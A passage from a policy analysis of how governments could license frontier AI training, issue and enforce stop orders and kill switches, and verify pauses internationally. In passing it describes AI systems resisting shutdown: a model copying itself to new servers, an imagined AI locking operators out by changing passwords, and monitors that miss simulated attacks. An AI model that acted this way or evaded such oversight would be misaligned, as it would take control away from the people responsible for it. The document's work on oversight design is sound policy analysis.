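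| Reactors | Danger to the public, or a wilful violation | The NRC | At once, if the order says so | NRC staff must show adequate evidence | NRC reviewers and inspectors |
| Aircraft | An unsafe condition | The FAA | At once, but the 737 MAX order came three days after the second crash | The maker must show that a design meets the rules; the FAA must justify a grounding | FAA staff and many company employees |
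| Mines | Death or serious injury likely before anyone can fix the danger | An inspector on site | At once | The government, if the operator objects | Federal inspectors |
| Gain-of-function funding | Experiments expected to make certain viruses more dangerous | The White House and funding agencies | At once for new grants | Nobody, since the government may withhold its own money | Staff who manage grants |

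### Proposals to license AI

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might one day require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The development licence would cover models that are stolen before release or used only inside the company. To get it, a developer might have to show that it had good security and had assessed the risks before training. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and would reserve it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and for which other rules seemed inadequate.

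They also sketched how a release decision could depend on the risk. If testers found no severe risk but were uncertain, the developer could release the model and monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, the developer could restrict those uses and check its customers' identities. If nobody could reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Further experiments might then need a regulator's approval.

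Belfield proposes introducing prior approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs and later submit risk assessments. In time, each frontier run might need approval from regulators, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. A run could start only if regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough. Security requirements would also become stricter. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security, and Belfield says no AI company in 2024 met the third, at which a company can probably stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees.

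Belfield's last stage is a "release gate", at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a company could release a high-risk model. They could also ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so if they found a problem they would not have to choose between approving the model and banning it.

AI companies have since proposed weaker versions. A plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but the evaluators could not block a release, even if they strongly advised against it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer could also release its model without penalty if the evaluators missed their deadline, and suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a short extension. The FDA's 30-day rule has a similar default, but the agency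 can stop a trial within those 30 days or later.

Anthropic's June proposal, by contrast, would let the government block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, models this power on the FAA's. He argues that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it is too early to adopt them. Neither company's plan would require permission to train a model, so officials would still have to deal with models that had already been trained.

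### China's assessment before release

China already requires a form of advance approval. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must register a public generative AI service and pass a security assessment before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, say companies must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are reliable. A national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical pass marks for the tests.

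This assessment mostly covers a model's outputs and does little to address catastrophes. Chinese officials have discussed biological weapons and loss of control in a separate, non-binding framework. Because the 2023 rules apply to public services, a company could also train a dangerous model and use it internally without this assessment.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks. The existing system would make that easier, because companies already file applications and a government-affiliated institute has begun to test relevant abilities. The institute examined 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they helped non-experts produce complete attack programs. Chinese developers have continued to release strong models under these rules, so a check before release need not cripple an industry. But a serious test for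 dangerous abilities might take longer than one for forbidden content.

### Free speech and due process

In the United States, a licensing law would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, argued that this stopped him from publishing and teaching his ideas, and a federal court agreed that his source code was speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That seems reasonable, since people read source code to understand an idea, but nobody reads weights for that purpose.

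Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system even if it restricts some speech, provided that developers have fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films before release only if they decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and proved their case there. The Court has since relaxed these requirements for licences that do not depend on what someone wants to say. The relaxed requirements would apply to a rule about the security of weights, but perhaps not to a test of whether a model will explain how to make nerve gas, because that test concerns the model's answers. If a court applied *Freedman* in full to such a test, the government would have to prove danger, and the law would lose one of the main advantages of prior approval.

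Congress could reduce this risk by setting short deadlines, guaranteeing fast court review and basing approval on security and technical abilities rather than opinions. It should also exempt research papers from approval. Mark and Scher warn that a rule letting officials classify AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional, and that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify it.

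Congress would have to create the licensing system. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance, so the Commerce Department could not safely base a licensing system on its existing powers. Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, is a smaller obstacle. A company has a stronger claim to a hearing when officials withdraw its licence than when it has never had one. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

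### Staff, skills and capture

A licensing agency would need experts who can earn far more at the companies they oversee. Khan estimates that an earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testers. With five leading developers and two major training runs each, the centre would have $10 million per run. If each developer instead released a new model every month, it would have

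$100 million / 60 = $1.7 million

per release, for all of its work. METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in alone used about $400,000 of computing. The number of reviews therefore matters as much as the budget. A regulator could license each company as a whole, checking its security and testing once a year, and reserve individual approval for the largest runs and the most capable models.

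Khan argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a market of private assessors. Congress could fund this through fees, as it already does for much of the NRC's work. Faster hiring would also help, but it would not close the pay gap.

When officials lack expertise, they may come to depend on the industry's judgement and serve its interests. This is called regulatory capture, and Boeing's influence over its own certification is an example. Khan notes that an AI regulator would almost have to hire people from the leading companies, and that some of these hires would later want to return. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, and rotating staff between roles. Anthropic has proposed that the government rate outside evaluators and assign the best ones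 to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. These measures would help, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise when a company's explanation was wrong.

Large companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The concern is reasonable whatever the company's motives. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, it would add 7 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run, but only 0.1 per cent to the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI. The government could charge small firms lower fees or help them with testing, but it should not exempt them from the tests, because their models can be just as dangerous.

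### The cost of delay

A slow review delays every applicant, including the great majority whose projects are harmless. According to Amodei, drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most will fail. A clinical hold lengthens the delay, and NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) warns that holds are particularly hard on young and specialised companies.

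Suppose that ten AI training runs a year each had to wait 30 days while 100,000 H100s stood idle. At the rental price assumed earlier, the yearly cost would be

10 × 100,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $1.44 billion.

The reviews would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the total yearly risk below 1.4 percent would consider them a waste of money. The calculation leaves out the delay in AI's benefits and any advantage the reviews would give foreign competitors.

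However, $1.44 billion is close to the most that idle chips would cost, because developers would know about the review in advance and could use the chips for other work, or apply while they were still preparing. The cost would be much higher if officials could extend the review whenever they liked, so the law needs to set a deadline for it.

The United States is trying to speed up reactor licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for decisions on building and operating reactors (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The NRC has since made its hearings more flexible and proposed letting companies begin some work on a site once it has accepted their application for review (NRC, *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing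 in Decades*, 2026). Its chairman said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Critics of AI licensing can fairly cite this as evidence that regulators tend to become too cautious, but it also shows that a government can speed up licensing without abolishing it.

### Approving models without agreed standards

AI regulators would have much less data on what makes a model safe than the FDA and the NRC have on drugs and reactors, which they have collected over decades. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Without agreed measures, officials might approve one company's model and reject a similar one from a competitor. If they insisted on a full safety case, they might have to refuse all the most advanced models.

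Regulators can also write standards too early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission built its older rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. In March 2026 the commission completed rules that can apply to any type of reactor. An AI rule based on today's training methods could become outdated far sooner.

Officials could approve the start of a training run without predicting what the model will be able to do. They could check whether the developer protects the model's weights, gives outside evaluators access and can halt the run if a scheduled test goes badly. A developer that met these conditions could start, and would need further approval only if a test found a dangerous ability. This would resemble a drug trial, in which a company may begin with a few volunteers long before anyone knows whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

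## Carrying out a stop order

After officials refuse a licence or issue an emergency order, somebody has to halt the computation, cut off access to the model or secure its weights. A developer can stop a training run within minutes, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

### A training run in progress

The developer's engineers stop a run by cancelling the job in the software that assigns work to the chips. They lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company can close the developer's account or switch off the servers, and as a last resort the data centre's operator can cut the power.

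Developers already interrupt large runs. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But if a developer can resume a run, so can anyone else with the last checkpoint. Suppose that officials stop a run of 10^26 FLOP when it is 80 per cent complete. The remaining work is

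0.2 × 10^26 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which a thousand Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers could finish in about 33 days. A site of that size is hard to find. The unfinished model may also be dangerous as it is.

An order therefore has to cover the checkpoints too. Officials could make the developer encrypt them and leave part of the key with a court, so that neither side could use the files alone. The developer could resume if it won its appeal. Encryption would secure only the copies the developer admitted to having.

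It is easier to show that the chips are no longer being used for training. If they are idle, the site's power use falls sharply, and the job records should show no training. If the developer uses them for other work, inspectors need detailed logs or monitoring that can detect training. As a last resort, Barnett suggests disconnecting the chips and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power, but this also prevents any other use of them.

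### A model in internal use

To end internal use, the developer has to withdraw its staff's access to the model, stop any agents running on it, cancel those agents' passwords and keys, and remove the model from the servers. It has to do the same for modified versions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful AI systems run across many computers.

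Some companies sell tools that can help carry out part of a stop order. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, has one that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. The tool limits what an agent can reach but leaves the model's weights in place.

The company can offer access logs and server records as evidence that it has complied, and officials can question its staff. These checks would probably catch a company that left its main internal service running, but they could easily miss a copy of the model on four Rubin chips, which are enough to run the largest open models.

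### Why deletion is hard to prove

An inspector can confirm that a file has gone from a particular disk. To prove that it has deleted a model, a company would have to show that no other disk anywhere holds a copy. The largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying one takes

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds,

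or about 13 minutes.

According to Barnett, even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not rule out a hidden copy of the weights, because someone might reconstruct them from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief, since it has the hardware. Barnett would therefore respond to a dangerous model by monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and watching for leaks, but someone may have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

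How much this matters depends on who needs convincing. A government dealing with its own company can question employees under oath and may accept some remaining doubt. A rival government has much less evidence and may assume that a copy survives.

Deleting a model's weights leaves fewer copies to steal, but it also destroys evidence. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, would require companies to preserve the weights and the system's records. Preserving them is the better rule for a temporary order, because investigators may need to run the model to find out what went wrong.

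### A model with open weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can take down its own copy, and download sites and cloud companies can refuse to host others. But people who have already downloaded the model can keep using it. Barnett thinks that if the developer shared the weights with only a few organisations, authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

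Governments might still be able to prevent large changes to an open model, which take far more computing than running it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher and colleagues, accepts that people will keep using models already released but would ban further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. The adjustment of Llama 3.1 described earlier used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/200 of that limit, so the ban would stop major improvements but allow small changes that could also be dangerous.

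A model that could run without human help would be even harder to contain. It might obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

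| Situation | Who must act | Evidence of compliance | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, or else its cloud company or data-centre operator | Power readings, job records and inspections | Checkpoints from which someone could resume |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Access logs, server records and interviews | A hidden copy on a few chips |
| Open weights | The developer, download sites, cloud companies and every holder | Removal from known sites only | Every copy that people have downloaded |

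### What a kill switch would consist of

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down completely. When writing the detailed rules, officials would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. They would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These measures all apply to models in operation, and the list does not include halting a training run.

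After an order, the company would have to warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, data from the company's systems or an inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand.

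Critics say that a kill switch is a weakness built in on purpose. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares it with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government a way to decrypt them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit the same access. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a kill switch endangers a service people depend on rather than their secrets. But if banks and power grids use AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once.

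Much of this objection does not apply to the bill because, unlike with the Clipper Chip, the government would hold no key that could be stolen. The developer would control the switch, and the government would order the developer to use it. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet can already cut off customers, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so an attacker who took over a developer's administrator accounts could shut down its models today. The law could reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and requiring essential services to keep a backup.

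CyberScoop also asks why foreign governments would rely on American AI agents that Washington could order switched off. Engineering can't resolve that concern, and the June order has given foreign customers good reason to worry.

A shutdown switch also has to work when the model itself is causing the problem. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. A shutdown command sent through those servers would not work, so the developer would need a separate way to cut their power or network connection.

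Someone also has to notice the danger in time to stop it. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has used an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to danger, according to Axios. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

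In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a stronger switch, in which chips run only with a valid licence. If a developer refused to cooperate, officials could stop it by letting its licences expire. CyberScoop's objection is much stronger here, because anyone who could block the licences could disable a great many chips at once. The think tank says existing versions need more protection against sophisticated attackers.

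### Whether penalties would deter a developer

The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay the penalty for

$81.3 billion / $10 million = 8,130 days,

or about 22 years. The limit applies to each violation, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains, so if a company committed ten at once, the money would last just over two years. But a company that wanted only to finish a training run would not need years. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days, which would add $290 million in penalties to about $140 million in chip rental. A rich company that expected to gain billions from the model could afford that.

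Court orders and prison terms are much harder to treat as a business expense. If a company ignored an injunction, a judge could hold it in contempt and keep raising the fines until it obeyed. Wilfully violating an emergency order could also bring up to ten years in prison, which executives would have to serve themselves. The company would need many engineers and suppliers to keep a large run going, and they might all be risking prosecution. A large American company therefore seems unlikely to defy a stop order openly.

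Secret defiance is more plausible. If a company thought it had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty for the same run would be

0.05 × $290 million = $14.5 million,

about a tenth of what the chips cost to rent. Doubling the maximum penalty would add another $14.5 million, while raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent would bring the expected penalty to $145 million. Governments would therefore do better to improve detection than to write larger fines into the law.

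Fines would have even less effect on a small group with little money, or on people beyond the reach of American courts. Belfield would also allow sanctions against the data centres that host forbidden runs.

### What one company's pause achieves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The blogger still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. A stop order with inspections would let outsiders confirm the dates.

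The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. That research could produce better methods that make up for most of the lost time. The project thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

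Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying this for 14 days with each new frontier model, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. The project's median estimates are:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
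| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both rows are very uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project, the original version of the forecasting model relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Success at coding may be a poor guide to other work. Still, the comparison suggests that an order that stops one large run but allows research and internal use to continue will not delay the field much.

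Stopping a project whose model has a dangerous defect prevents that danger even if competitors continue. But if the danger comes from an ability that competitors will soon have too, the order delays it only until they catch up.

The usual worry about a stop order is that China will take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and research. An American slowdown would also slow them, because they would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. There is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from copying, so a government should not rely heavily on these figures.

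### Projects abroad and military projects

A developer facing a stop order might move to another country. It could copy the weights there in minutes, but would still need a data centre with enough chips to continue training. Belfield's plan to keep advanced chips from countries that refuse oversight would leave it with fewer places to go. The plan would work best against a company at the start of a large run, since one with only a fifth of its training left could finish at a much smaller site. American courts could still act against any executives and property left behind.

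Military projects are harder to stop, because the government that would issue the order is running the project. A president could halt one by an ordinary command, but other governments would want proof that it had stopped. Barnett notes that a government's refusal to admit inspectors would be a problem even if it had no secret AI project, since the absence of one would be just as hard to verify.

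In 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors argued that if one country tried to build a superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project through cyberattacks or other sabotage, which they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), several experts at RAND replied that cloud computing leaves no central site to knock out, and that countries struggled to judge their rivals' progress even on nuclear weapons. Their objection is persuasive, and a government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless data centre.

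### A verified international agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that countries agree to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. Countries would also move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limits less effective, and inspect each other.

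Koopmanschap and Barten compared Scher and colleagues' proposal with seven others, only three of which set thresholds. One would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the other two would regulate runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27. The largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be lawful with permission under those two proposals, but it is 500 times Scher and colleagues' limit.

A low limit requires much more inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, monitoring would cover any group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller groups pose little risk of breaking the ban. But a thousand Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers would reach it in under two days. Inspectors would have to find every site of that size and many far smaller ones, including some that look like ordinary buildings in satellite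 images.

Supporters point to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The political prospects for a similar agreement on AI are currently poor. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China. China's leadership called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have nevertheless taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

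In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking one, and would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

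People who expect slower progress have less reason to accept the drawbacks of an immediate pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November debate in which Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. Even Erdil's figure is high enough to justify preparing an agreement, since working out how to verify one could take years.

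### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible to restrain AI, and judges whether governments could reverse each one:

| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that make training limits less useful; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
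| Difficult | Chips too widespread to track; chip production in too many places; training split across small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; a world with more competing powers, or a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of international inspections; weak deterrence |

Governments can reverse many political setbacks, since a later government can accept inspections that an earlier one refused, but they cannot make people forget a better algorithm or take back every copy of a model. Many of these developments also make others worse. For example, more efficient training makes each untracked chip matter more, and an AI that can do AI research by itself would make limits on human researchers much less effective.

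Barnett recommends that governments keep the option of stopping AI by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips' use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and beginning talks with rivals. Barnett presents these steps as relatively cheap and says they do not amount to a halt. Most would also help a government that only wanted to enforce particular safety precautions.

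Better algorithms could seriously weaken the full plan. Barnett acknowledges that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no government could monitor all such chips. A halt lasting more than a few months would therefore probably need limits on research, without which the plan would only delay the danger. Such limits are hard to enforce and, in the United States, would face strong free-speech objections.

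Some of the early steps also have drawbacks that Barnett understates. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from cloud companies instead. That would keep chips in large, visible data centres, but it would also make small companies and universities depend on a few very large firms, some of which develop frontier models themselves. Barnett counts the political influence of AI companies among the threats to restraint, and this measure could increase it. Tracking sales and requiring reports would avoid that problem, so governments have a stronger case for starting there.
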